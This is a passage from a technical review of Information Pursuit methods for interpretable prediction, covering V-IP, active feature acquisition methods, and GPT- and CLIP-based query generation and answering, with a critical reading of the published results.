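$$\text{softmax}_\tau(a)_j = \frac{e^{a_j/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{a_i/\tau}}, \qquad \nabla_a \text{loss} \approx \frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial\, \text{softmax}_\tau(a)}{\partial a}$$

At a low temperature $\tau$, nearly all the weight goes to the query with the highest score. The researchers lower $\tau$ from 1 to 0.2 during training. The gradient is biased because it estimates the effect of choosing another query from the slope of the loss at the current choice, without giving the predictor that query's answer. By the formula for $S_{k+1}$, the slope for query $j$ also depends on its answer $x_j$. Training therefore requires every answer for every example, even though the finished program needs only the answers to the queries it chooses.

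The remaining decision is which histories to train on. The ideal histories are those the greedy rule would produce, but they aren't available until there is a good querier. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore begin with random histories. For each one, the program draws a number $k$ between 0 and the size of the query set and reveals $k$ randomly chosen answers. Every history can then occur, as the proof requires, but most are nothing like a sensible line of questioning, and fitting them uses some of the networks' capacity. After several hundred passes through the data, the program switches to histories produced by having the current querier ask $k$ questions about each example, so the histories change as the querier improves.

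On most datasets, the second phase improved accuracy for the same number of queries. The random phase mainly saves computing time. Skipping it and starting with the querier's own histories usually worked slightly better than using both phases, but it is much slower because each history takes many passes through the network.

### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget, the same number of queries for every input. The confidence rule is G-IP's threshold of $1-\epsilon$ for the highest posterior. Where even the complete input leaves doubt, the program might never reach it. For such tasks, Chattopadhyay and colleagues propose a stability rule, which stops when the entropy has hardly fallen for a set number of steps:

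$$H(Y\mid S_k) - H(Y\mid S_{k+1}) \le \epsilon$$

The left-hand side, averaged over the possible answers, is the information gain of the query. The stability rule is therefore a noisy version of G-IP's stopping condition, because it uses one observed answer instead of the average. An answer that changes the leading label and increases the entropy also satisfies the inequality, even though the posterior is not stable, so the waiting period is necessary. V-IP never computes a gain, so a question's usefulness can be judged only after V-IP has asked it.

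### Results against G-IP and reinforcement learning

The first experiments use the five tasks from 2022. They compare V-IP with G-IP, two reinforcement learning methods called RAM and RAM+, and a baseline that asks questions in random order and uses V-IP's predictor. In reinforcement learning, a network learns a strategy by trial and error from a numerical reward. RAM is rewarded for its prediction after the last query, and RAM+ for its prediction after every query. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against explanation length, scaled so that perfect accuracy at every length would score 1.

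| Task | Random order | RAM | RAM+ | G-IP | V-IP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 0.557 | 0.662 | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.716 |
| HuffPost topics | 0.423 | 0.389 | 0.431 | 0.691 | 0.680 |
| MNIST | 0.868 | 0.916 | 0.920 | 0.964 | 0.956 |
| KMNIST | 0.775 | 0.832 | 0.841 | 0.872 | 0.911 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.735 | 0.770 | 0.804 | 0.831 | 0.849 |

V-IP beat both reinforcement learning methods on every task. It beat G-IP on two tasks and lost to it on three. (The paper's appendix gives 0.664 for V-IP on HuffPost, which doesn't change the order.) The V-IP figures are averages of five runs, but G-IP was so slow that the researchers ran it only once, so its variation between runs is unknown.

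Chattopadhyay and colleagues had conjectured that G-IP would do better where data are scarce and its generative model fits, and that V-IP would do better where a good generative model is hard to learn. The KMNIST results fit this conjecture. Given every patch, V-IP's predictor classified 95.8% of the characters correctly, compared with 94.3% for the 2022 autoencoder, so the generative model was limiting G-IP's accuracy.

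V-IP didn't make the explanations shorter. On birds it averaged 18.8 queries and 75.2% accuracy, compared with 14.7 queries and 76.7% for G-IP in 2022. On KMNIST it needed 20.3 queries for 91.6% accuracy, while G-IP needed 12.9 for 91.0%. HuffPost explanations still averaged 196 queries. The posteriors also remained overconfident. On FashionMNIST the program was supposed to stop at 99% confidence, but about one prediction in eight was wrong.

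V-IP took 0.11 seconds per step on MNIST, over 400 times faster than G-IP's 47 seconds, which made larger problems practical. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, and the queries are 49 overlapping patches of 8×8 pixels. V-IP reached 93.6% accuracy after an average of 9.8 patches, compared with 95.5% for a black-box network that saw the whole image. In one example, the first patch shows a dog's snout, which resembles the left side of a cat's face, and most of the probability moves to "cat". Later patches distinguish the two animals, and after one showing the left ear, the model is more than 99% confident in "dog".

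These chains are less concise than they seem, since ten patches would cover over 60% of the photograph if none overlapped. The answer to a patch query is also only a block of pixels, which a deep network interprets, so the reader has to guess what the network found there. A yes-or-no answer about a bird's belly requires less guessing.

### Diagnosing patients

Medical diagnosis is a more natural use for a program that asks questions. SymCAT is a set of synthetic patients based on a symptom-checking website, with versions for 200, 300 and 400 diseases. MuZhi and Dxy contain real cases from Chinese health websites. Every method gets 20 queries, each about one symptom. Among them, BSODA uses a generative model, as G-IP does, and REFUEL uses reinforcement learning.

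| Dataset | Symptoms | Diseases | BSODA | REFUEL | V-IP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SymCAT-200 | 328 | 200 | 55.6% | 54.8% | 68.1% |
| SymCAT-300 | 349 | 300 | 47.5% | 48.2% | 59.9% |
| SymCAT-400 | 355 | 400 | 44.6% | 43.8% | 51.3% |
| MuZhi | 66 | 4 | 72.6% | 71.8% | 70.6% |
| Dxy | 41 | 5 | 81.1% | 75.7% | 80.6% |

One synthetic patient reports itching skin, and the model first asks about other skin problems. The eleventh question reveals painful urination, which leaves balanitis and genital herpes as the main candidates. The model then asks about several symptoms typical of balanitis. The answers are all no, and it gives herpes a probability of 80%. A doctor could follow these steps and object to any of them.

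V-IP clearly beat the other methods on the synthetic patients but not on the real ones. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute this to the size of the real datasets. MuZhi and Dxy each have only about 500 training cases, which they consider too few to train a good querier and predictor, whereas a generative model can rely on its built-in assumptions. This would explain BSODA's results, but not why REFUEL also did better on MuZhi. The differences are small in any case. V-IP's results had a standard deviation of 1.1 points on MuZhi and 1.9 on Dxy, and the figures for the other two methods come from an earlier publication. The safest reading is that V-IP's advantage disappears on datasets this small.

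The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning did worse because its reward is sparse, so a single success or failure after a long series of questions makes it hard to tell which question helped. V-IP and RAM+ both get a signal after every query, and RAM+ did beat RAM on all five tasks. But RAM also trains its predictor together with its strategy, while the random baseline used V-IP's predictor, which had learned from all kinds of histories. This is probably why RAM scored below random order on HuffPost. Part of V-IP's lead may therefore come from a better predictor rather than better questions.

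### The same method for costly measurements

*Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (Covert, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes nearly the same method, developed at the same time for a different purpose. Dynamic feature selection, also called active feature acquisition, is for cases where each part of the input takes time or money to obtain, as with tests in an emergency department. Features replace queries, and their measured values replace answers. The features don't need to be understandable to people, as long as a few of them are enough for a good prediction.

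Their derivation is shorter because it starts from the cross-entropy. If the predictor is perfect, the expected loss after one more feature $x_i$ is

$$H(Y\mid s) - I(x_i;Y\mid s)$$

so the feature with the largest gain again has the smallest loss. The proof also states a condition that matters for explanations: the program must choose each feature without access to the label or to features it hasn't measured. The choice then carries no information of its own, and the predictor can ignore it. V-IP meets this condition, since the querier receives only the history. The saliency methods in the 2022 comparison did not.

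To train through the discrete choice, Covert and colleagues add random noise to the scores and give the predictor a blend of features in which one dominates. V-IP's predictor always gets one real answer instead. To measure how much the choice of training histories matters, Covert and colleagues also compared training on the program's own histories with training on random ones, using MNIST with single pixels as features.

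| Pixels revealed | Own histories | Random histories |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69.5% | 57.8% |
| 20 | 95.0% | 81.9% |
| 50 | 97.5% | 88.3% |

Random histories satisfy the condition in the proof because all of them can occur. The 13-point gap at 20 pixels comes from limited networks and limited training, which the proof leaves out.

Covert and colleagues make an important comparison that the V-IP experiments lack, testing adaptive selection against a good fixed list of features that is the same for every input. They used six tables of data, three of them from emergency medicine, and averaged AUROC over budgets of one to ten features. For a yes-or-no label, AUROC is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. For predicting whether a patient would respond to fluids, adaptive selection scored 86.6% and the best fixed list 83.3%. For diabetes the figures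 were 96.0% and 95.9%, and on the other four tables the advantage was between 1.3 and 1.7 points. Adapting the questions therefore helped, though often not by much. An earlier reinforcement learning method did worse than the best fixed list on all six tables. The benefit of adaptive selection was larger on MNIST, where it classified almost 90% of images correctly using ten pixels, roughly 10 points more than the best alternative.

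### Estimating the gain itself

Because V-IP's querier produces only a choice, nobody can tell whether the chosen question is worth asking. Gadgil, Covert and Lee (2023), in *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection*, train a network to estimate the gain of every query. Their method, DIME, records how much the predictor's loss falls when an answer arrives:

$$\Delta = \ell\big(\hat P(Y\mid s),\,y\big) - \ell\big(\hat P(Y\mid q(x),s),\,y\big)$$

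where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy. If the predictor is perfect, the average of $\Delta$ is exactly the information gain. For "has horns?" among the four animals, $\Delta$ is 2 bits for the bison and 0.42 bits for each of the others, which averages to the familiar gain of 0.81 bits. A network that learns to predict $\Delta$ with the smallest squared error will settle on this average.

Because the program estimates the gain from every query, it can divide each gain by the cost of the measurement and choose the query with the highest ratio. It stops when no ratio exceeds a threshold. This helps when no test will settle a patient's condition. Under the confidence rule, the program would keep ordering tests, while DIME stops because it estimates that they would add nothing. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, DIME reached nearly 97% accuracy after seeing about 15 of 196 patches.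 It outperformed a baseline that represents both V-IP and the method of Covert and colleagues, though only narrowly on images. The baseline used only Covert's way of training through the discrete choice, so the comparison did not test V-IP directly.

The accuracy of the estimates depends on the predictor. Gadgil and colleagues show that the network learns the true gain plus the predictor's error before the answer, minus its average error after it, with both errors measured as KL divergences. The hesitant predictor from the earlier example makes no error before the question about fur and an error of 0.32 bits after it, so DIME would estimate the gain at 0.68 bits instead of 1 and, like V-IP, would ask about horns first. But DIME's mistaken estimate is at least visible, and a reader could compare each question's expected gain with what its answer actually changed.

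*Distribution Guided Active Feature Acquisition* (2024) returns to generative models, using a newer type called ACFlow to supply the distributions needed to calculate the gains. *Learning-To-Measure* (2025) deals with training data that has missing answers, which are common in hospitals and which V-IP's training doesn't allow for. It proves that minimizing the loss one step ahead still leads to the greedy choice if the pattern of missing answers doesn't affect how the queries rank.

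### Looking further than the next answer

All these methods judge a query by its immediate effect. *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (Norcliffe, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues that maximizing information gain can be the wrong aim even for a prediction made right after the next query. Suppose one query would leave three labels with probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, and another would leave them at 70%, 15% and 15%. The greedy rule prefers the first query because it leaves an entropy of 1 bit, compared with about 1.18 bits for the second. But a program that must then name a label would be right 70% of the time after the second query and only 50% of the time after the first. Information gain rewards ruling out unlikely labels, which may not help someone who wants one answer.

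How much the greedy rule loses over a longer series depends on the data. Schütz, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AFABench*, constructed a dataset where the loss can be calculated. The features form several blocks of ten, and only one block is relevant to a given input. An additional feature, the context, indicates which block it is, but reveals nothing about the label by itself. With $n$ blocks and no noise, the greedy rule needs an average of

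$$\frac{13(2n+1)}{16}$$

features to identify the label, while the best strategy needs 3.25 for any $n$ of two or more. With three blocks the greedy rule needs 5.69, and with five it needs 8.94.

Some methods look ahead by considering possible values of the features they haven't measured yet. *Acquisition Conditioned Oracle for Nongreedy Active Feature Acquisition* (2023) describes a method that considers likely values of the unmeasured features, given the measured ones, and searches for the set of further features that would predict the label best at an acceptable cost. It then measures one feature from that set and repeats the process. SEFA, a network by Norcliffe and colleagues, does something similar with a hidden representation. It encodes each feature separately, draws many possible values for the missing ones, and calculates how strongly each feature would affect the label probabilities.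 It gives more weight to labels that are already likely, which addresses the objection about 50% and 70%.

On three synthetic tasks where one feature determines which others matter, SEFA came close to the best possible strategy. In the hardest task, it needed 5.08 measurements on average to find all the relevant features, compared with 5.67 for DIME and a minimum of 5. On three ordinary tabular datasets, from banking, housing and particle physics, it beat the next best method by only 0.3 to 1.5 points.

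AFABench gives the broadest comparison so far. Its main results use the same predictor for every method, which removes the ambiguity in V-IP's comparison with reinforcement learning. Schütz and colleagues found that greedy methods were often among the best. Looking ahead had a clear advantage on three datasets: the dataset with blocks, a clinical trial and FashionMNIST. A version of the Acquisition Conditioned Oracle did well on all three. The reinforcement learning methods can in principle find the best strategy, but they varied a lot between runs and generally did not match this version of the Oracle. On the dataset with blocks, one of them learned to measure the context feature, though not always first, and another never did. Weak predictors therefore do not fully explain the bad results for reinforcement learning in 2023. However, Norcliffe and colleagues found that one reinforcement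 learning method did better than DIME on MNIST and on a task of locating tumours from DNA data.

Two methods from 2026 try to plan ahead without the instability. *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) uses a straight-through estimator, as V-IP does, but passes the gradient back through the entire series of choices. An early query can then get credit for making a later one useful, which isn't possible in V-IP because it trains each choice separately.

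Feng, Li and Li (2026), in *BRiG-AFA*, keep to ordinary supervised training and work backwards from the end. For the last query in the budget, a function estimates the loss of the final prediction, which is the quantity V-IP minimizes. With $b$ queries left, the function $R_b$ estimates the final loss if the program asks $q$ now and chooses well afterwards:

$$R_b(s,q) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{q'} R_{b-1}\big(s \cup \{(q,q(X))\},\,q'\big)\Big]$$

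In the exclusive-or case, where two answers are uninformative alone but together determine the prediction, $R_2$ is zero for either of the useful questions and 1 bit for any other, so the program starts with a useful one. On a benchmark designed to require planning, the program was more accurate than the one-step version by 4.8 points with a budget of two and 4.4 points with a budget of three, with standard errors of 2.2 and 1.1. Feng and colleagues say that a comparison with the leading methods needs more experiments.

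Planning ahead would also change how a reader makes sense of a chain. In a greedy chain, each question is selected because its answer is expected to change the posterior. A program that plans might select the context feature first, without changing the probabilities, and the reader would have to look at later questions to understand why.

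## August 2023: questions written by GPT-3 and scored by CLIP

V-IP made Information Pursuit fast, but training it still requires an answer to every query for every example. The bird dataset has 312 attributes for each of 11,788 photographs, or about 3.7 million labels. Koh and colleagues note that each label came from a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert. ImageNet has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, so answering a list of 4,495 queries for each one would need nearly six billion labels.

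In *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions*, Chan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023) used the large language model GPT-3 to write the queries and CLIP to answer them. V-IP learns to choose among the queries as before. They call the method FM+V-IP, where FM stands for foundation models, a common name for large pretrained models like GPT-3 and CLIP.

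### From a class name to a list of queries

The program sends GPT-3 one prompt per class. The prompt for the Blue Jay is a request for "the useful visual attributes (and their values)" of that bird category. GPT-3 returns a list of attributes with one or more values each, such as "Color: Blue, White, Black" and "Size: Medium". The program reverses each pair to get a short phrase, such as "blue color" or "medium size", and merges the phrases for all the classes into one query set. For other tasks, only the class names and the word "bird" change in the prompt.

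The lists have 204 queries for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, 518 for the birds and 4,495 for ImageNet. GPT-3 never receives a photograph, so the queries reflect what people write about each class. The prompt specifies visual attributes, but the program doesn't check that the phrases are visual or even well formed. For example, one query in a bird chain is "white pattern: pied".

Chan and colleagues compared GPT-3's bird list with the 312 original attributes, using CLIP to answer both. Accuracy was similar for the first 16 queries, and after 96 queries GPT-3's list was about 7% better. The comparison is reasonable, although GPT-3's list had 206 more phrases. It doesn't support the suggestion in the paper's abstract that the new method beats V-IP with human annotations. V-IP had reached 75.2% accuracy on the birds after an average of 18.8 queries when a network trained on those annotations supplied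 the answers, compared with about 65% after 50 queries using GPT-3's phrases and CLIP's answers.

### CLIP scores as answers

The CLIP score is the dot product of CLIP's vectors for the image, $\mathcal{I}(x)$, and the phrase, $\mathcal{T}(q)$, both of length 1. The program standardizes this score to get the answer:

$$q(x) = \frac{\mathcal{I}(x)\cdot\mathcal{T}(q) - \hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}$$

Here $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the training scores over all images and all phrases. An answer of 1 means that the phrase's score for the image is one standard deviation above that mean. The charts show answers above 0 in green and those below 0 in red, like the yes and no answers in earlier chains. But a phrase that matches every image fairly well is green for all of them, which is one reason these numbers are hard to interpret.

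Zero also now stands for two things in the vector that represents the history, a question that the program hasn't asked and an exactly average answer, so the networks can't distinguish the two. The original V-IP avoided this by using 1 for yes and −1 for no.

Training has the same two phases as before, but the networks grow with the query set, because both have an input for every query and the querier also has an output for each. The longest list has 46,845 phrases about human actions. Its networks have 236 million parameters and are trained on only 7,639 images.

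The questions in one chain for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, come in an order that is easy to follow, even if the individual numbers aren't. "Partial cloud cover" and "thick fur texture" separate buildings from animals. "Light traffic" then separates outdoor from indoor buildings, and "rectangular windows" helps to tell skyscrapers, castles and bridges apart.

### Does the list need filtering?

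*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) also used GPT-3 and CLIP to avoid hand labelling. Its method trains a layer of concept scores to follow CLIP's scores, then predicts the label from a weighted sum for each class, using only 25 to 35 concepts per class. It also filters GPT-3's list of concepts, cutting it from 177 to 142 for CIFAR-10. It removes "a cat" and "a horse" because they match class names, "4 wheels" because the list already contains "four wheels", and "a mechanic" because no training images match it well enough.

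Chan and colleagues argue that V-IP needs no such filters, because useless queries have no information gain and the querier will not select them. This follows from the definition of information gain for queries that have the same answer for every image and for queries whose answers always match the answers to an earlier query.

CLIP's answers rarely meet these conditions exactly. "Tiny" and "small" get slightly different scores, and the second score can help correct an error in the first. Suppose two equally likely labels remain, and each word gives the wrong answer one time in ten, with independent errors. The first answer then provides 0.53 bits and the second another 0.21, although the words mean nearly the same thing. Real errors on near-synonyms probably occur together, which would reduce the second gain. The paper's constant query is "Is the car red?", asked of bird photographs, where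 the true answer is always no. But its CLIP score varies from bird to bird, and may well be higher for red birds.

The argument is weakest for class names. Take the query "Is it a Blue Jay?" and suppose that the answer is always correct. With $n$ equally likely labels, the chance of a yes is $1/n$. The label determines the answer, so the gain equals the entropy of the answer:

$$I = \frac1n\log_2 n + \frac{n-1}{n}\log_2\frac{n}{n-1}$$

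| Equally likely labels left | Gain from asking about one of them by name |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.045 bits |
| 50 | 0.14 bits |
| 10 | 0.47 bits |
| 4 | 0.81 bits |
| 2 | 1 bit |

Chan and colleagues consider only the start of a chain with many classes, where the information gain is close to zero. The gain rises as answers rule out labels, and with two labels left it reaches one bit, the most a yes-or-no answer can provide. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, it is 0.47 bits even before the first question.

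A visual feature that perfectly separates the last two candidates would also provide 1 bit, tying with the class name. If the answer about the feature is wrong one time in ten, the feature's gain falls to 0.53 bits, and the greedy rule prefers the class name. This is likely to happen with CLIP, which is more reliable on class names than on details. The chain would then end with "Blue Jay: yes" as the reason for predicting a Blue Jay.

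Experiments with concept bottlenecks suggest that a model will use class names if it can. When Oikarinen and colleagues turned off their filters, the three largest weights for "automobile" went to "cars", "car" and "a car". In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) built a bottleneck called LaBo from longer GPT-3 descriptions and raw CLIP scores. They normally remove class names from the concepts, but leaving them in raised accuracy by 0.03 to 1.8 points on all five tasks they tested.

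Matching on class names also misses some phrases that indicate the class in other words. LaBo's most heavily weighted concepts for flowers include "member of the daisy family" and a statement giving a flower's scientific name. A scientific name isn't visible in a photograph, but its CLIP score may be a good clue to the species. Chan and colleagues used the LaBo lists in some of their experiments and acknowledge that some of the phrases are not visual.

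Chan and colleagues also describe filtering as necessary for good accuracy in label-free bottlenecks. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and got 86.56% without filters and 86.26% with all of them. They filter mainly to make explanations readable and to save computation. On Chan and colleagues' own unfiltered lists, the label-free bottleneck needed 80 concepts to reach 92% on CIFAR-10, while V-IP reached about 95% with 25. The bottleneck also failed to generalize on the birds. V-IP can therefore predict well from an unfiltered list, but this doesn't make the resulting chain a good explanation. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) still filters, removing concepts that resemble a class name or another concept and those that rarely occur in the training data.

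### Results against the two bottlenecks

FM+V-IP was more accurate than the label-free bottleneck on CIFAR-10 and less accurate on ImageNet and the bird dataset. The two methods used different image networks.

| Task | FM+V-IP | Label-free bottleneck | Image network for FM+V-IP | Image network for the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.11% (30 queries) | 86.40% | CLIP, ViT-B/16 version | CLIP, ResNet-50 version |
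| ImageNet | 67.11% (45 queries) | 71.95% | CLIP, ViT-B/16 version | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet |
| Birds | 63.55% | 74.31% | CLIP, ViT-B/16 version | ResNet-18 trained on the birds |

V-IP needed only five queries to reach 86.84% on CIFAR-10, but much of its lead over the bottleneck probably comes from a better image network. Chan and colleagues also tested V-IP with different versions of CLIP. With 15 queries, it reached 96% with the largest version but only 79% with the ResNet-50 version, which the bottleneck used to reach 86.40%. On the other two tasks, the bottleneck had the advantage in image networks, because its network had learned from the task's own labels.

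The numbers of queries and concepts aren't directly comparable either. The answers to V-IP's five queries are all its predictor receives about an image. The bottleneck's 25 to 35 concepts are those with a nonzero weight for one class, and the other classes have their own concepts. V-IP's predictor is also nonlinear, so it can get more out of each answer.

Chan and colleagues attribute both losses to CLIP, whose answers they consider too noisy on ImageNet and too coarse for the details that distinguish bird species. The LaBo results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Yang and colleagues reached 71.8% on the birds with raw scores from a version of CLIP that divides images into larger patches than the one Chan and colleagues used. They combined the scores for about 10,000 phrases, 50 per species, all at once. Errors can partly cancel out across thousands of noisy scores, but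 much less so across a chain of 50 questions.

Training probably also contributed to the loss on the birds. On ImageNet, V-IP needed about 200 queries to match a network that received every answer, but on the birds it never matched that network, even with more queries. Chan and colleagues suggest that a better network architecture might close the gap. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) turned more than 40 existing image classifiers into bottlenecks without using CLIP, and report higher accuracy than bottlenecks that depend on it.

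To compare V-IP with LaBo, Chan and colleagues trained V-IP on LaBo's unreduced phrase lists for flowers (24,960 phrases), aircraft (36,324) and human actions (46,845). V-IP reached comparable accuracy with only 2% to 5% as many queries as LaBo. At LaBo's default of 50 concepts per class, each of these tasks has about 5,100 concepts, so V-IP would need roughly 100 to 255 queries. Few people would read a chain of even 100 phrases.

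LaBo also works with fewer concepts. Yang and colleagues measured an average accuracy over 11 tasks of 85.7% with 50 concepts per class, 83.8% with five and 79.0% with one. V-IP's advantage is therefore clearest at the smallest sizes, where choosing the phrases separately for each image should help most. Concept bottlenecks have also begun to vary the number of concepts they use. *AnyBottle* (2026), for example, arranges its concepts in a fixed order and stops early on inputs where it is already confident.

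### How often the answers are right

Chan and colleagues also checked CLIP's answers against the bird annotations. They turned each score into a yes or no using a threshold chosen on validation images. On the test images, CLIP agreed with the annotations 88.2% of the time, averaged over attributes. Chan and colleagues conclude that the remaining noise has little effect on interpretability.

Whether 88.2% is good depends on how often the correct answer is yes. *FineTag* (2018) describes the 312 attributes as 28 groups, such as bill shape and eye colour, with 3 to 14 possible values each. If a typical bird has about one value per group, about 28 of the 312 answers (9%) are yes. Always answering "no" would then match the annotations about 91% of the time.

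This is an estimate, because a wing can have several colours and a hidden tail has none. Always answering "no" would match CLIP's 88.2% if an average photograph had about 37 yes answers. *Learning Compositional Representations for Few-Shot Recognition* (2018) confirms that yes answers are rare in this dataset, as it found only 130 attributes that applied to at least five of the 200 species. There is reason to expect that slightly more than 9% of answers are yes. A threshold above every score means always answering "no", so a threshold chosen purely for accuracy should do at least as well as that on the validation images. Even so, if the 88.2% covers all 312 attributes, it is probably close to what one could get without CLIP.

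*Recognizing Part Attributes with Insufficient Data* (2019) uses average precision, a better measure for such unbalanced labels. It measures how well the scores rank images that have an attribute above those that don't, so a model can't score well by always answering "no". Reporting accuracy for the attributes V-IP selects would also help. Early in a chain, V-IP tends to select questions for which yes and no are about equally likely, and an average dominated by rare attributes barely reflects accuracy on those questions.

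The annotations are also unreliable, so a disagreement between CLIP and an annotation isn't always CLIP's mistake. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examined the 112 attributes that concept bottlenecks commonly use. The label for an individual photograph matched the majority label for its species only about 82% of the time. Some of the mismatches are crowdworkers' errors, and others arise because a feature is hidden or differs between males and females.

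Asking people to judge the matches avoids this problem. For LaBo, Yang and colleagues showed people the ten images with the highest CLIP scores for a concept and asked which of them it described. Averaged over 11 tasks, people selected only 14.1% of the images, partly because the CIFAR photographs have low resolution. Oikarinen and colleagues ran a similar test on ImageNet, but with their trained concept layer and after filtering, and 76.4% of the ratings agreed that the concept described its ten highest-scoring images. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but they suggest that raw CLIP scores are a poor guide to whether a person would say a concept describes an image.

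### Turning a ship into an airplane

As with a concept bottleneck, a person can correct a wrong answer in a chain. Chan and colleagues demonstrate this with a CIFAR-10 photograph of an airplane, which the model classifies as a ship after six queries. The third query is "a nest", and its answer is 0.1873, slightly above average, although nothing in the photograph resembles a nest. When they change this answer to −1 and leave the other five unchanged, the model predicts "airplane" with high confidence.

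The example also shows that numerical answers are hard to correct. Someone who sees no nest knows that the answer should be lower, but not whether it should be −1, −0.3 or −2. The researchers also kept the last three queries, although the querier might have selected different ones after the corrected answer.

Oddly, the absence of a nest also favours an airplane over a ship, though neither usually contains one. The score for "a nest" probably reflects something else about the photograph, since CLIP scores can carry information about an image beyond what their phrases describe. Saralajew and colleagues describe the problem this causes for concept bottlenecks. If a score for "curved beak" actually tracks the species as a whole, the predictor learns to treat it as evidence about the species. When a person looks at the beak and corrects the score, the new number no longer means what the predictor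 learned it to mean.

A single successful edit can't show how serious this is, especially when the person making it already knows the correct label. A better test would have people correct answers without knowing the label, then count how many predictions this fixed and how many it made wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues counted both outcomes for a related kind of edit. Changing the weights of five pairs of ImageNet classes in their bottleneck corrected 38 predictions on the validation images and made 17 correct ones wrong.

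## 2024: a network that answers yes or no

The CLIP scores that Chan and colleagues used as answers removed the need for hand labelling. In 2024, however, Chattopadhyay and colleagues argued that these scores make the explanation unreadable. Their argument starts from what a history tells a reader. After $k$ answers about an image $x$, the history narrows the possibilities to the set of images that share those answers:

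$$\{x' : q_i(x') = q_i(x)\ \text{for}\ i = 1, \ldots, k\}$$

The model's posterior and its next question depend only on this set. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore call a history interpretable only if a person can look at any image and tell whether it belongs to the set. "Mammal: yes" meets this condition because anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a mammal.

CLIP scores are hard to interpret as answers. When the researchers trained V-IP on ImageNet with standardized CLIP scores, the first query was "ingredients label", and the answer for one photograph was −1.35. Nobody can tell which other photographs would get that score. The second query was about dorsal fins. After 11 queries, the posterior was concentrated on the bison, the bighorn sheep and the Arabian camel, but the last query was about shrimp, which has no obvious relevance to distinguishing these three hoofed mammals.

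No one can look at a picture and measure "ingredients label" on CLIP's scale. The problem isn't simply that the answer is a number, since a doctor knows what "Temperature: 39.2 °C" means and can check it with a thermometer. The definition also requires the answers to be correct. If the answerer gives "mammal: no" for a photograph of a dog, a reader will leave that photograph out of a set it belongs to.

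### Training targets from GPT and CLIP

The researchers trained a separate network, Concept-QA, to answer "Is the concept present in the image?" for any concept in the query set. They did so because reading a positive standardized score as yes and a negative one as no gave the right answer only 51% to 58% of the time in their tests.

The network learns from example answers, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues produce without human annotators. They assume that each photograph mainly shows the object named by its label, so the label alone rules out many concepts.

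For each class, the program sends GPT the list of concepts and asks whether each is "salient for recognizing" that class. GPT can reply "yes", "no" or "depends". A "no" sets $P_{GPT}$ to 0, and the other two replies set it to 1. The researchers used GPT-3.5 but switched to GPT-4 for the birds, where GPT-3.5 did poorly.

For each training image, the program also computes the CLIP score $s_C$ of every concept $C$. It rescales the scores so that the lowest for that image becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and then multiplies:

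$$P_{CLIP} = \frac{s_C - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}, \qquad t = P_{GPT} \times P_{CLIP}$$

The product $t$ is the training target. For a photograph of a tiger, GPT's reply for "a garment" is no, so the target is 0 whatever the CLIP score. Whether a tiger has white fur depends on the animal, so $P_{GPT}$ for "white" is 1 and the target is the CLIP score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the scores for this photograph run from 0.14 to 0.30 and "white" scores 0.26, the target is $0.12/0.16 = 0.75$. For an orange tiger with the same range and a score of 0.18 for "white", it would be 0.25.

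Concept-QA receives CLIP's vectors for the image and the concept, but not the label. It computes a probability $p$ that the concept is present, and training minimizes

$$-\,t \log p - (1-t)\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p = t$. For images that look alike to CLIP, the network settles on the average of their targets. It can thus learn from pictures alone that a photograph of a tiger is unlikely to count as showing a garment. After training, a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the dataset, turns $p$ into a yes or a no. The paper puts the network at 70,000 parameters, although the layer sizes it lists imply about 700,000. Either figure is tiny beside CLIP, which brings the total to about 150 million.

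The targets conflate whether a concept is typical of the class with whether it is visible. A tiger in a circus costume still gets a target of 0 for "a garment". Grass behind the tiger also gets 0, unless GPT counts grass as salient for tigers. The rescaling also gives the best-matching concept a 1 in every photograph, even when nothing on the list matches, so a target of 0.75 is not a 75% probability in the ordinary sense. The later discussion of guarantees covers whether the class knowledge in these targets leaks into the answers.

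### How often the answers are right

GPT's concepts come without correct answers, so the researchers supplied their own for a sample. They took 1,000 random test images from each dataset. For each answering system, they drew 250 image-concept pairs it had answered yes and 250 it had answered no, then pooled the pairs from all the systems. The main text gives a total of 2,500 pairs per dataset, but the appendix gives 2,000. The researchers judged every pair with no option for unclear cases. Each person judged about 500 pairs in 20 minutes, or about 2.4 seconds per pair.

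One of the rival systems was BLIP-2, a multimodal model, meaning one that takes an image and a written question and writes an answer. The version below contains the language model FlanT5. Each cell gives accuracy and then F1, a score that ignores correct no answers:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct yes}}{2 \times \text{correct yes} + \text{wrong yes} + \text{wrong no}}$$

| Answerer | ImageNet | Places365 | Birds | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
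|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-QA | 87%, 0.56 | 83%, 0.45 | 80%, 0.54 | 80%, 0.62 | 80%, 0.38 |
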